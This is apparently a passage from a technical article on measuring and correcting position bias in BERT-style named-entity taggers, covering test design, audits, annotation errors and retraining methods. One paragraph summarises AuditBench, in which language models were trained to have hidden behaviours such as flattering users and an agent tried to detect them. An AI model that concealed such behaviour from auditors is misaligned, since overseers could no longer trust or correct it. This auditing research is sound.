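The name terms cancel inside each bracket and the place terms cancel between the brackets, leaving only the interaction. If the interaction is close to zero for every pair of names and scores are lower in late places, the error depends on the place. If scores differ between names but not between places, the error depends on the name. A large interaction means the place matters more for some names than for others.

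A reasonable test might use 40 surnames, ten sentences and five places, which makes 2,000 inputs for each filler text. The sentences should make it obvious that the surname refers to a person, as in "The lawyer ___ told reporters", so that the correct label is the same for every surname. All the surnames should have the same number of word pieces so that swapping them doesn't move the rest of the sentence. To draw conclusions about surnames in general, the tester should treat the 40 names as a sample too, and the bootstrap should resample names as well as sentences.

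Interactions are easy to misread when the results are percentages. These numbers are invented:

| Surnames | Recall at position 21 | Recall at position 461 | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 96% | 2 | 0.71 |
| Rare | 85% | 74% | 11 | 0.69 |
| Also place names | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.69 |

The log-odds of a proportion p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly the scale on which the tagger's output layer adds up evidence. In percentage points, the drop is far larger for rare surnames than for common ones. In log-odds, the two drops are nearly equal, so a late position probably has the same effect on both groups, and the rare names started with less margin. Surnames that are also place names, such as "London", have a larger drop on both scales. This is a real interaction, perhaps because the tagger is more likely to predict locations in late positions.

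The points scale is more useful to someone who has to remove names from medical records, because it counts missed names. The log-odds scale is more useful for working out whether the tagger treats rare names differently in late positions.

### An audit that changed the names

In an audit for IQT Labs, the research group of the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, Calix and Ben-Joseph tested a tagger that was a version of XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), which Meta pretrained on text in about 100 languages. They took 13 classic novels with annotated characters, replaced the characters' names with names from another language, and compared the tagger's recall for these names with its recall for English names. They counted a difference as bias only if recall was at least 20% higher or lower than for the English names.

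Calix and Ben-Joseph found no language that crossed that threshold until they tried Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in Taiwan and was not in the pretraining data. They suspected that the tagger had trouble with the unusual character combinations in Saisiyat names. To test this, they added one such combination (a colon, a vertical bar and an apostrophe) to the end of names from the other languages, and recall fell for all of those languages. Adding "son" instead raised recall. *Interrogating RoBERTa*, Fischer's account of the same audit, gives the example of "Sofía" becoming "Sofíason".

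This is good evidence that the spelling of a name affects recall, because the story around the name stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that rarity is the reason. The rare string is punctuation, so the altered names may no longer look like words, and "son" is both common and a typical ending of English surnames. A better comparison would add rare strings of ordinary letters, and common endings that don't suggest a name, such as "ing".

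The audit is a reason to be cautious about position tests that compare different names in different places. If the late names happen to be more unusual than the early ones, recall will fall with position even in a tagger with no position bias.

### Names that outweigh their context

A tagger may also label a name by its most familiar type when the sentence clearly indicates another type. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) study this problem, called name regularity bias, in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*. In one of their examples, taggers label "Gonzales" as a person although the sentence is about a city.

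The test set for measuring the bias consists of Wikipedia sentences containing ambiguous names. In each sentence, an ordinary tagger confidently mislabelled the name, while a second tagger, which used only the surrounding words, confidently labelled it correctly. After a human check, 5,275 sentences remained. A control set contains 5,192 sentences with the same names, in which both taggers were right. For example, "Obama" is a Japanese city in the test set and the president in the control set.

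A BERT-base tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 had an F1 of 92.19 on the ordinary test set, 98.67 on the control set and 75.54 on the hard set. It found the boundaries of more than 99% of the names, so nearly all its errors were in the type it assigned. A larger BERT did no better. The gap between the control and hard sets is convincing evidence because both sets have unfamiliar names and the style of Wikipedia, so neither feature can explain it. But Ghaddar and colleagues chose the hard set's sentences because another tagger had mislabeled them, so 75.54 does not estimate performance on ordinary text.

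The problem persists in newer models. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for entity recognition in classical Sanskrit, includes 1,227 mentions of names used with a less common meaning. Fine-tuned models gave 27.4% to 32.6% of these mentions the label for the name's more common meaning, at least as often as they gave the correct label.

A position test that uses only names like "Obama" in their usual sense may show no difference between positions because the name alone determines the label. If a tester uses ambiguous names instead, some errors at late positions would have happened at early positions too, and the tester needs the early results to estimate how many. Including the same names in both their usual and unusual senses would also show whether the tagger uses context less at late positions.

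### Words beside the name

Small changes in nearby text can also alter a label. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) looked for such changes in 500 CoNLL-2003 test sentences in *Breaking BERT*. For each entity that a BERT tagger had labelled correctly, they ranked the other words by how much deleting each one lowered the score for the correct label. They then replaced these words with synonyms in that order until the label changed or no words were left.

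Replacing words with synonyms made the tagger mislabel 36.3% of the entities completely and another 51.0% partly. One synonym was enough in more than three quarters of the successful cases. The words that mattered most were usually one or two places from the entity and were often verbs. In "The Republic of China bought flowers", changing "bought" to "purchased" left only "China" labelled as a location.

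These are worst-case figures, because the procedure searches for the most damaging change. When Dirkson and colleagues left out the ranking step, complete mislabelling fell from 37.3% to 9.5% and partial mislabelling from 52.8% to 20.1%. These lower figures are a better guide to what an accidental change of wording might do, and they are still large compared with the position effects in published tests. Some of the replacements were also poor synonyms, such as "paddled" for "surfed" in a phrase about the Internet, and human judges found the altered sentences less grammatical.

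This makes filler text a serious confound, as in the "Bitar" example from Ben Amor and colleagues. The fixed-length design controls for most of this by keeping the same filler blocks directly before and after the target, but Dirkson and colleagues found some cases, mainly in lists, where a change more than 20 words away altered the label.

A tester can measure the effect of the filler by keeping the target in one place and changing the text around it. If this changes 5% of the labels and moving the target changes 6%, most of the changes after a move could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The tester would then have to check whether moving the target consistently makes labels worse, not just different, across several filler texts.

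Dirkson and colleagues also replaced the entities themselves with others of the same type. The tagger got at least one of 50 candidate replacements wrong for 97.5% of the CoNLL-2003 entities. This is another worst-case figure, and sometimes only the capitalization changed, as from "New York" to "NEW YORK". Still, it is a good reason to use 40 surnames in a crossed design rather than two or three.

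### Different causes with the same outputs

Even if the results hold for all the names and filler texts, and position does seem to matter, the tester still doesn't know why. The position vectors for late positions may have had too little training. The text before the name may draw attention away from the useful clues. If the tagger is a hosted service, its software may cut long inputs into windows and leave the name beside a cut. Each of these causes could produce exactly the same pattern of recall across positions.

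More testing won't necessarily help. Let n be the number of word pieces before a name and p its position number. With CLS at position 0, p is always n + 1 in ordinary input. Suppose the loss in score is b(p) + d(n), where b is the effect of the position number and d the effect of the preceding text. Now take any function h and replace the two effects with

b(p) + h(p) and d(n) − h(n + 1)

The total is the same for every input, because h(p) and h(n + 1) are equal and cancel. The data could fit a tagger whose loss comes entirely from position numbers, one whose loss comes entirely from the preceding text, or any mixture. A black-box tester can't tell which of these it is, however many inputs the test includes.

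### Changing the position numbers and reading the weights

The phase shift that Sinha and colleagues used changes p but not n, so any change in the output must come from b.

In a hypothetical test, recall is 92% for sentences alone, 90% when the tester raises their position numbers by 440, and 85% when the tester puts 440 word pieces of filler before them. The position numbers account for about two points of the seven-point drop. The other five come from the filler, or from a combination of filler and position. The split is approximate because shifting a sentence leaves a gap between CLS and the first word, and BERT's normal training did not include such gaps.

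The fine-tuning experiments by Sinha and colleagues also hint at where such effects originate. Average scores were lower with a shift than without one even when the shift was the same in training and testing, so a mismatch between fine-tuning and testing can't explain the drop. Pretraining may have left the models better at handling text near the start, and fine-tuning on three small datasets may not have been enough to correct this. A black-box tester could not have found this out.

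For relative position schemes, which phase shifts don't affect, a tester with the weights would have to change the distance terms themselves.

One can also inspect the position vectors directly. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* uses linear regression to predict each position number from its vector, with an average error of 34 places for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa and 1 for GPT-2. BERT's vectors therefore seem to mark a word's place only roughly, so a BERT tagger is probably more likely to react to broad regions of the input than to exact positions.

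That is only a clue, because information in a vector may not affect the labels, and fine-tuning can change the vectors. Intervening on the model gives much stronger evidence. For example, Yu and colleagues retrained their BERT retriever with its position vectors set to zero.

### The debate about black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a general case against relying on outputs. They argue that black-box results depend too much on which inputs the auditors think of, and that auditors can't study a system's parts separately. The results also give developers little help with repairs, because the main option is to train on the failed examples, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

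They recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives auditors the code, documentation and training data. They count probability scores as grey-box access, between black-box and white-box, so by their definition a tester who uses scores has a little more than black-box access.

Their distinctions work well for taggers. A tester needs the weights to test whether the position vectors are at fault, and needs to inspect or change the attention layers to test whether filler draws attention away from the useful clues. With the service's code, a tester could determine within minutes the effect of cutting a document into windows. Black-box access also doesn't provide the label counts used to choose the tests, since they require the training data.

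Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box access and argue that it is the minimum an auditor should have. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor needs the released model's outputs to see exactly how it behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. They accept that black-box access is not always enough, for instance when an auditor needs to know what the developers intended.

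In a test for position bias, the tagger's outputs are the best evidence of whether it misses names that appear late in the text, and examining its weights would not replace them. Cen and Alur are right on this point. Casper and colleagues are also right that outputs are a poor basis for explaining the misses.

More recent evidence complicates the claim that white-box methods are better at finding problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and gave an AI agent various tools to identify those behaviours. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 51.6% to 58.0% of the time with the three best tools. All three were black-box methods in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. The white-box tools did worse, although they helped with some models.

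The result arose partly because the agent often used the tools' output poorly, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the white-box tools. The models generate text, and the agent only had to name the behaviour, not explain how the model produced it. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect a bias from outputs, but it doesn't weaken the argument about causes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats black-box access as the minimum for assessing leading AI systems and recommends deeper access for high-stakes questions. In practice, outside auditors of those systems get only the access that developers choose to allow. Testers of taggers often have deeper access. The weights of bert-base-NER and Privacy Filter are public, so a tester who finds an effect in their outputs can investigate the cause. If a hosted tagger's weights are private, the tester should report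 the effect without claiming to know its cause.

### When a test finds no bias

The IQT Labs team tried more than a dozen languages before finding bias with Saisiyat names. If they had stopped at twelve, they would have found no bias by their standard, which would have been accurate for the names they had tested. Fischer points out that the world has more than 7,000 languages and asks whether auditors should test them all.

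Some arithmetic shows how little twelve passes can prove. If a share q of all languages would fail the test, the chance that twelve languages chosen at random all pass is

(1 − q)¹²

If the model fails on a fraction q of all languages, the probability that twelve randomly chosen languages all pass is (1 − q)^12, which is above 5% for any q up to about 0.22. Twelve passes are therefore compatible with the model failing on more than a fifth of all languages. The real sample was weaker evidence than a random one because the team began with widely spoken languages, which were the most likely to appear in the model's pretraining data.

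Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A test at positions 21, 121, 241, 361 and 461 depends on the assumption that recall changes smoothly between them. That seems plausible for BERT if its vectors mark position only roughly. It would fail for a service that cuts its input every 200 tokens, because recall might drop only within a few words of each cut. Adding a few randomly chosen positions is an easy way to check. The test also gives no information about positions beyond the last one, or about inputs with separators if none of the test inputs had any.

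A flat result can be misleading even for the positions tested. The names may be so easy that the tagger gets them right everywhere. Some names may do better in late positions and others worse, leaving the average unchanged. A crossed design would reveal this. The scores can also fall without changing the labels, and a small test may lack the power to detect a drop.

Cen and Alur note that a significance test can reject the hypothesis of no bias but can never confirm it. They suggest that auditors can reverse the hypotheses when the burden of proof should fall on the developer. For a tagger, the starting assumption would be that recall drops by at least the agreed threshold, say half a point, and the data would have to rule that out. A small test normally favours the developer because it will probably find no bias, but with the hypotheses reversed, a developer who wants to clear the tagger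 has a reason to provide enough data.

A tester who finds no bias should state the limits of the test along with the result. For example, the tester could report that "in 494-token inputs with three kinds of filler, recall for surnames in news sentences fell by less than half a point between positions 21 and 461". This is useful and much safer than claiming that "the tagger has no position bias".

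### From the probe to users' documents

When a probe does find a bias, users may see far fewer errors than it suggests. One reason is that names are not spread evenly over positions. Suppose recall drops by two points between positions 100 and 300 and by seven points after that. If 70% of the names in users' documents come before position 100, 25% come between 100 and 300, and 5% come later, the average loss is

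0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.85 points

Probe text also differs from real writing. The best check is to test the model on long documents like those users send, with at least a sample of the names correctly labeled.

Testing each name in these documents at two positions is better than comparing early names with late ones, because early and late names also differ in other ways. A news report may give a person's full name in the first paragraph and only the surname after that, and a list of contacts may come at the end. The tester first runs the model on the original document, with the name at position 450, for example, and then deletes text from the beginning so that the name moves to position 100. The few sentences just before the name are kept, so the name and its immediate context are the same in both versions, and all the text is real.

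Deleting the beginning of a text can remove legitimate evidence, such as an earlier mention of the full name, so the tester should report those cases separately. If the remaining cases show a drop similar to the one in the probe, there is good reason to expect a similar drop in actual use. If they show no drop, the probe may have measured a reaction to artificial text.

Marcińczuk (2024), in *Transformer-based Named Entity Recognition with Combined Data Representation*, comes close to such a check. He trained taggers based on XLM-RoBERTa large on single sentences, then tested them on three layouts: single sentences, windows of up to 256 tokens filled with several sentences, and sentences with context on both sides. These are the average F1 scores over five runs:

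| Test set | Single sentences | Filled windows | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (English) | 92.43 | 90.82 | 91.79 |
| GermEval 2014 (German) | 86.95 | 84.09 | 85.57 |
| CNEC 2.0 (Czech) | 81.98 | 76.73 | 79.83 |

On CoNLL-2003, the loss in filled windows was 1.6 points, while BERT lost 2.3 points by the tenth copy in the duplication test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ and a filled window includes names at early as well as late positions. But they make it unlikely that the loss in the duplication test was only a reaction to repeated sentences. The sentences added to fill the windows should have helped by providing context, so the harmful effect may be larger than the net loss.

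Marcińczuk also found a much larger problem with short inputs. Taggers trained on filled windows had an F1 of 93.03 on filled windows of CoNLL-2003 text but only 60.50 on single sentences. Late positions can't explain this drop, because a single sentence occupies early positions, which also appeared throughout training. The cause must be the short input itself or something that comes with it. Testing only for losses in late positions would have missed this drop of more than 32 points, so the shortest inputs that users send belong in the test too.

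### Annotation errors that look like bias

The labels that testers treat as correct are sometimes wrong. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) reports that 186 sentences in the CoNLL-2003 test set, or 5.38%, contain at least one wrong label. In the first sentence of the set, "China" has the label for a person. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) corrected 7.0% of all labels in the English dataset. With the original labels, 47% of the supposed errors of leading taggers were correct predictions, compared with 6% after the corrections.

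Such errors can imitate position bias if they are more common in some places than in others. Suppose a tagger correctly labels 96% of names everywhere, but the annotators mislabelled 1% of early names and 6% of late ones. If the tagger never happens to agree with a wrong label, its measured recall will be

- early: 0.96 × 0.99 = 95.0%
- late: 0.96 × 0.94 = 90.2%

The tagger appears to lose nearly five points, although its true accuracy is the same in both places. This could happen in natural documents if, for instance, the annotators grew careless towards the end or had trouble with tables of results.

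A test that moves the same sentence to different positions is much better protected against annotation errors. The annotation moves with the sentence, so if the tagger's label stays the same, the score does too, even when the annotation is wrong. An annotation error can still make a change for the worse count as an improvement. For example, if the original annotation wrongly labels "China" as a person, a tagger that labels it as a location in an early position and as a person in a late one will score better in the late position.

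Usually few enough labels change that someone can read them all. In the invented McNemar example, 100 of the 2,000 entities changed between right and wrong. Someone could check those by hand in an hour or two, preferably without knowing which label came from which position. They are also the most valuable entities to check, because borderline names are likely to be hard for annotators as well as taggers.

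Mistakes in dividing the text can also affect test results. *CoNLL#* (2024), another corrected version of the CoNLL-2003 test set, fixes wrong sentence and token boundaries as well as wrong labels. If a dataset splits one sentence in two, the second half becomes a new input that starts at position 1 without its opening words. A tagger may then make an error at an early position that the position did not cause. Using a corrected test set avoids most of these problems, but the scores are not comparable with those published for the original.

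### Which claims the evidence can support

This table assumes that the tester can choose the inputs and see the labels, but has no access to the weights, code or training data.

| Claim | Black-box evidence | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The label for this name differs between these two inputs | Supported | The same result when the inputs are run again |
| Recall for these names is lower at position 461 than at 21 in this filler | Supported | A paired comparison with a confidence interval |
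| The drop is not specific to a few names | Supported with an extra control | Many names, each tested in every place |
| The drop is not a reaction to certain words nearby | Supported with an extra control | Fixed neighbouring text and several kinds of filler |
| Any drop is below the threshold for inputs like these | Supported with an extra control | Enough sentences for the whole interval to fall below it |
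| Users will see a similar drop | Supported with an extra control | Labelled long documents and a manual check of changed labels |
| The position vectors cause the drop | Out of reach | The weights, to change position numbers or vectors |
| Skewed training data caused the bias | Out of reach | Copies of the model trained on data with different skews |
| The tagger has no position bias on any input | Out of reach | More than any finite set of tests can provide |

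## Retraining the tagger to remove the bias

Unlike black-box testing, retraining requires labelled training data and a model that one can fine-tune. Anyone can download and fine-tune BERT or bert-base-NER, but users of a hosted tagger can usually only report the problem to the company that runs it.

The best change to make in training depends on what the tests found:

| Test result | Change to try | What the developer must control |
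|---|---|---|
| Scores fall when a sentence moves later, and the training inputs were short | Context perturbation (CP) | The training inputs |
| Scores fall when only the position numbers change | Random position perturbation (RPP) | The position numbers during training |
| Scores fall in long inputs even if the sentence stays at the start | CP, or training on full windows | The training inputs |
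| The tagger favours a label at positions where it was common in training | Training with a bias model | The loss function, and label counts by position |
| Scores are low on very short inputs | Adding single sentences to the training data | The training inputs |
| Scores fall only beside the places where a service cuts its texts | Cutting the texts differently | The service's code |

Software faults are worth ruling out before retraining. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) studied 180 text classifiers built on the BERT and GPT-2 designs. Some software puts padding on the left of shorter texts, so a word's position number depends on how much padding comes before it. For the GPT-2 classifiers, changing the amount of padding changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons. The BERT classifiers had padding on the right, and none of their labels changed.

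Numbering only the real tokens solved the problem if the classifiers were also trained with this numbering. When Kasa and colleagues introduced it only after training, accuracy fell or the predictions collapsed.

### Random position perturbation

RPP changes the position numbers of the training sentences and leaves the text alone. For each input, the training program picks a new position pᵣ for the first word and moves all later tokens by the same amount:

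τ = pᵣ − 1

new position = old position + τ

The CLS token stays at position 0. In this example pᵣ is 200, so τ is 199:

| Token | CLS | Grant | scored | twice | . | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shifted position | 0 | 200 | 201 | 202 | 203 | 204 |

"Grant" keeps its person label, but the sentence might start at position 37 or 450 the next time it appears in training. A name that always opens its sentence therefore appears at positions throughout the window, and its position number is no longer a useful clue. After training, the tagger uses the usual numbering again.

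Ben Amor and colleagues draw pᵣ at random from between l and M − l, where l is the number of tokens in the input and M is the window size of 512. For the six-token example, pᵣ lies between 6 and 506. As a result, the first word never appears at position 1 in training, though it usually will in use, and inputs of more than 256 tokens have no permitted shift. Leaving some inputs unshifted would fix both problems. *SeqPE* (2025), which proposes a different position scheme, shifts only about 10% of its training data.

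The interval also covers the window unevenly when inputs are long. A 200-token input can start anywhere from 200 to 312, so it always covers positions 312 to 398 and never reaches positions 1 to 199. This hardly affects short sentences. *Doc2FRC* (2026), a paper on translating whole documents, compares random offsets with a newer variant that makes every position equally likely in training. Both improved on the paper's baseline.

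RPP closely resembles an earlier method for machine translation. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) trained English–German translation models with a random offset of 0 to 500 and used no offset afterwards. They joined ten sentences into one input and scored the translation of the first sentence before and after moving it to the end. The ordinary model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 28.81 to 20.74, while the score of the model trained with random offsets fell only from 28.51 to 27.06. Both models scored practically the same on ordinary test sentences.

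This is strong evidence that random offsets can make a model much less sensitive to position. Kiyono and colleagues also found the largest gains on rare words, probably because a rare word occurs at only a few positions in ordinary training data. Rare names might benefit in the same way. But Kiyono and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while a BERT tagger starts with pretrained position vectors and has only a few epochs of fine-tuning to change them.

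Developers can use RPP only if they can set the position numbers. Common BERT software accepts these as a separate input, so the change takes a few lines of code. Developers could not use RPP through a hosted fine-tuning service that accepts only labelled texts.

Unlike CP, RPP also can't train the tagger to handle preceding text, which is one possible cause of the bias. It raises a word's position number without putting any text in front of the word.

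### Context perturbation

CP takes n sentences from a training batch that together fit into the window and makes n long inputs from them. Each input contains all n sentences in a different random order, with SEP between them. Every word keeps its label.

Suppose that sentences A, B and C have 4, 5 and 6 word pieces. Three sentences have six possible orders, and the program might pick these three:

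| Order | A starts at | B starts at | C starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A SEP B SEP C | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| C SEP A SEP B | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| C SEP B SEP A | 14 | 8 | 1 |

The tagger now has to label sentence A at the start, middle and end of an input, with different text around it. Names that open their sentences are no longer concentrated at the start of the input.

In this draw, B never comes first and C comes first twice. When three different orders are picked at random, a given sentence has a one in five chance of never coming first. The imbalance evens out over several epochs if the program draws new orders for each one. A developer with little data could instead use the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, which put every sentence in every place exactly once.

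CP needs only new training inputs, so it works with any encoder and with a hosted fine-tuning service. Ben Amor and colleagues say both methods need little computation, but this is truer of RPP. They trained with batches of 16 sentences, and 16 medium-length CoNLL-2003 sentences will often fit into one window. When they do, CP puts each sentence in 16 long inputs, so a training step processes about 16 times as many tokens.

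The joined sentences are also unrelated, which may teach the tagger to ignore neighbouring sentences even when they contain real evidence. Luoma and Pyysalo's taggers gained nearly two points of F1 from such evidence. If the training data consists of whole documents, it is probably better to fill the windows with real neighbouring sentences and start the windows at different places in the document. The training data should still include some single sentences, because Marcińczuk's taggers did very badly on them after training only on filled windows.

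### Results on four datasets

Ben Amor and colleagues trained BERT taggers with each method and repeated the duplication test. These are the average F1 scores over five runs:

| Dataset and copy | Ordinary training | RPP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, sentence alone | 90.66 | 90.91 | 90.88 |
| CoNLL-2003, fifth copy | 89.04 | 90.23 | 90.20 |
| CoNLL-2003, tenth copy | 88.35 | 89.64 | 90.00 |
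| OntoNotes 5.0, sentence alone | 83.89 | 83.90 | 83.82 |
| OntoNotes 5.0, fifth copy | 82.06 | 81.91 | 81.76 |
| OntoNotes 5.0, tenth copy | 81.76 | 81.42 | 81.46 |

On CoNLL-2003, the gap in score between a sentence alone and its tenth copy shrank from 2.31 points to 1.27 with RPP and 0.88 with CP. The gains at the tenth copy are about eight and ten times their standard errors, respectively, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. Scores on single sentences rose slightly, so neither method hurt performance on ordinary inputs.

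RPP changes only position numbers, and it removed nearly half of the gap. Position numbers therefore probably cause a good part of BERT's loss on this dataset, though varied training might also make a tagger more robust in general.

Both methods improved scores on the two part-of-speech datasets. On UD English, CP raised the tenth copy's score from 95.0 to 95.7, almost exactly what the ordinary tagger scored on single sentences, and RPP raised the fifth copy's score from 95.04 to 95.41. On TweeBank, CP raised the tenth copy's score from 74.4 to 78.12, and RPP raised the fifth copy's from 75.24 to 77.25. TweeBank is by far the smallest of the four datasets and had the largest gain.

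Ben Amor and colleagues suggest using RPP when positions near the fifth copy matter most and CP for later ones. The CoNLL-2003 scores only weakly support this, since the two methods differ by just 0.03 points at the fifth copy. CP looks like the better default because it did about as well at the fifth copy, did better at the tenth, and needs less access to the model. But this test may unfairly favor CP, because CP's training inputs also consist of several sentences with separators between them.

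### Why OntoNotes did not improve

On OntoNotes, the tenth copy's score was about 0.3 points lower with either method. That difference is little more than one standard error, which suggests that neither method helped but is too small to show that either did harm. There was room to improve, since the ordinary tagger had lost 2.1 points by the tenth copy.

On OntoNotes, both methods lowered precision for the person class, and only RPP raised its recall. On CoNLL-2003, both methods improved precision and recall for persons, and by more than for the miscellaneous class, whose positions are less skewed. Ben Amor and colleagues suspect that the methods' randomness worsened results for some OntoNotes classes, but they don't explain how.

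Dataset size doesn't explain the result well. OntoNotes has about seven times as many inputs as CoNLL-2003, so its taggers might already have seen enough late words, but the experiments left out the longest quarter of the sentences, and the ordinary tagger still lost two points.

The loss on OntoNotes may instead be mostly a reaction to repetition. RPP trains on single sentences and CP on joined sentences that normally differ, so neither method trains a tagger to handle ten copies of a sentence. This would explain why both failed. A developer could test this explanation by surrounding OntoNotes sentences with neutral filler rather than copies. If the ordinary tagger's loss disappeared, RPP and CP would have had little position bias to remove.

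The methods may also have removed useful evidence. When every training input is a single sentence, a low position number also marks the start of a sentence, where a capital letter is weak evidence of a name. A tagger that can no longer rely on the number may mistake more capitalised words for people. OntoNotes has 18 entity types, including products and works of art, so it offers more chances for such mistakes than CoNLL-2003, which has four. This explanation is a guess. It fits the fall in precision, but CP leaves a separator in front of each sentence, which should make the start easy to find.

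### Training with a bias model

RPP and CP change the training inputs. Another approach keeps the inputs as they are and adjusts how much the model learns from each example. Ko and colleagues did this for question answering, using the training set in which every answer was in the first sentence.

Their method combines the main model with a bias model, a fixed table that knows only where answers tend to be. If p is the main model's probability for a position and b is the bias model's, the combined probability during training is

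p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The training program calculates the loss from p̂. When position alone predicts the right answer, the loss is small and the main model learns little from the example. The main model has to learn from the text what the table can't supply. After training, the developer removes the table and uses p alone.

These are BERT's F1 scores after training on the skewed set:

| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
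|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Random position numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Bias model, plain product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Bias model, learned weight | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

The plain product barely helped, probably because the bias values that Ko and colleagues chose were too small. They set log b to 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, which makes a position in the first sentence only e¹, or 2.7, times as likely as one elsewhere, even though every answer in the training data was in the first sentence. The most successful version multiplied log b by a weight that the model learned for each example. The weight averaged 7.42, which raises the ratio from 2.7 to about 1,700.

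On the full training set, where answers were spread over the passages, the F1 was 88.63 with ordinary training, 88.87 with the plain product and 88.44 with the learned weight, so the method did little harm when there was no severe skew to correct. It worked less well on some skewed data. On news articles, training on first-sentence answers gave an F1 of 27.99 with the ordinary method and 44.50 with the learned weight, compared with 69.94 for training on the original data.

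The random position numbers in the table are similar to RPP, which shifts the whole input. Ko and colleagues instead drew 384 of the 512 available numbers and sorted them, which left gaps between neighbouring words. This lowered the score on answers in the first sentence by five points, possibly because BERT's pretraining had no such gaps.

Shuffling the sentences of each training passage gave an F1 of 81.90, slightly better than the best bias model. Ko and colleagues object that shuffling corrupts the passage, so a model can't learn to reason across sentences. This objection matters less for a tagger trained on single sentences, because CP keeps each sentence whole and the sentences don't form a longer passage.

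### A bias model for taggers

The same idea can work for a tagger, with label rates in place of answer positions. The version below is derived from Bayes' rule, but it is not a published result, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Let p(k) be the tagger's probability for label k at some word. Let r(k | i) be the rate of label k in position band i of the training data, and r(k) its overall rate. During training, the program uses the combined probability

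q(k) = p(k) · [r(k | i) / r(k)] / Σₘ p(m) · [r(m | i) / r(m)]

and the loss for a word with correct label k is −ln q(k). In use, the factor in brackets disappears and the tagger returns p(k).

Take the invented label rates from the label counts: persons make up 30% of words in early positions, 5% in late ones and 10% overall. Suppose the tagger gives some word a 0.5 probability of being a person:

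| | Early position | Late position |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for "person" | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 |
| Factor for every other label together | 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 |
| Combined probability of "person" | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Loss if the word is a person | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| Loss if it is not | 1.58 | 0.39 |

Ordinary training would give a loss of 0.69 in all four cases. With the bias model, a late name produces about five times the loss of an early one. The training program raises the tagger's score for "person" in proportion to 1 − q, which is 0.68 for the late name and 0.21 for the early one, so the tagger learns over three times as much from the late name. It also learns more from early words that aren't names than from late ones, which makes it less likely to label every doubtful early word as a person.

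Dividing by r(k) keeps the tagger's overall label rates correct. Assume that, for words with a given label, the evidence in the text doesn't depend on the position. Writing w for that evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | w, i) ∝ P(k | w) · r(k | i) / r(k)

Training pushes q towards the left-hand side, the true probability given both the text and the position. The formula for q has the same form as the right-hand side, so p ends up as P(k | w), which no longer depends on position. The average of P(k | w) over all the words in the training data is r(k).

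For example, a word whose text gives no evidence has a true probability of being a person of 0.30 early and 0.05 late. With the division, the tagger can match both by learning p = 0.10, which the early factors adjust to 0.30 and the late factors to 0.05. In use, it returns 0.10, the overall rate. Without the division, it would have to learn p = 0.50 to match both, and in use it would return 0.50 for such words, although only a tenth of them are persons.

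The weak result for the plain product in question answering isn't much of an argument against this version, because the tagger's table would contain the logarithms of the real rates. There are better reasons for caution:

- The method needs label counts at every position. If the training data has no words past position 60, there are no rates to correct, and the position vectors there still get no training. RPP and CP supply those positions.
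- When each training input is one sentence, the table treats the legitimate tendency of names to open sentences as bias and removes it too.
- The assumption about evidence often fails. News reports tend to give full names early and surnames later, so names are easier to recognise in early positions.

After CP, the label rates are nearly the same at all positions, so the factors are all close to 1 and a bias model has almost no effect. A bias model would be most useful for long documents that a developer doesn't want to rearrange, such as hospital letters. These may nearly always name the patient at the top, and shuffling their sentences would destroy the structure that the tagger needs to learn.

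### Resampling

Resampling tries to correct a skew by repeating some training examples or dropping others. Researchers have mostly used it to help taggers with rare entity types. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Sentence-Level Resampling for Named Entity Recognition*, repeat whole sentences, because a model such as BERT needs the words around a name. One of their formulas sets the number of times that a sentence s appears in the training data:

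f(s) = 1 + ⌈√(Σ rₜ · c(t, s))⌉

Here c(t, s) is the number of words of entity type t in the sentence, rₜ is −log₂ of that type's share of all words, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. If one word in 16 is part of a person's name, r is 4 for that type. For a sentence with two such words and no other entities, the sum is 8 and its square root is 2.83, which rounds up to 3, so the sentence appears 1 + 3 = 4 times. A sentence without entities appears once.

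This formula raised a BERT tagger's F1, averaged over entity types, from 58.60 to 65.22 on a small set of anatomy texts. On CoNLL-2003, the best of four formulas raised it only from 88.20 to 88.94. An older method that drops words from inside sentences lowered the CoNLL-2003 score to 86.91, though it helped on two smaller datasets.

A developer could use the same approach for position by repeating sentences with late names, but it would probably work less well. *Majority or Minority* (2024) points out that changing the number of sentences doesn't correct an imbalance between words, because adding or removing a sentence also adds or removes its other words. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (2022) describes a similar problem for texts with several labels, where repeating an example for its rare label may also add to the common one.

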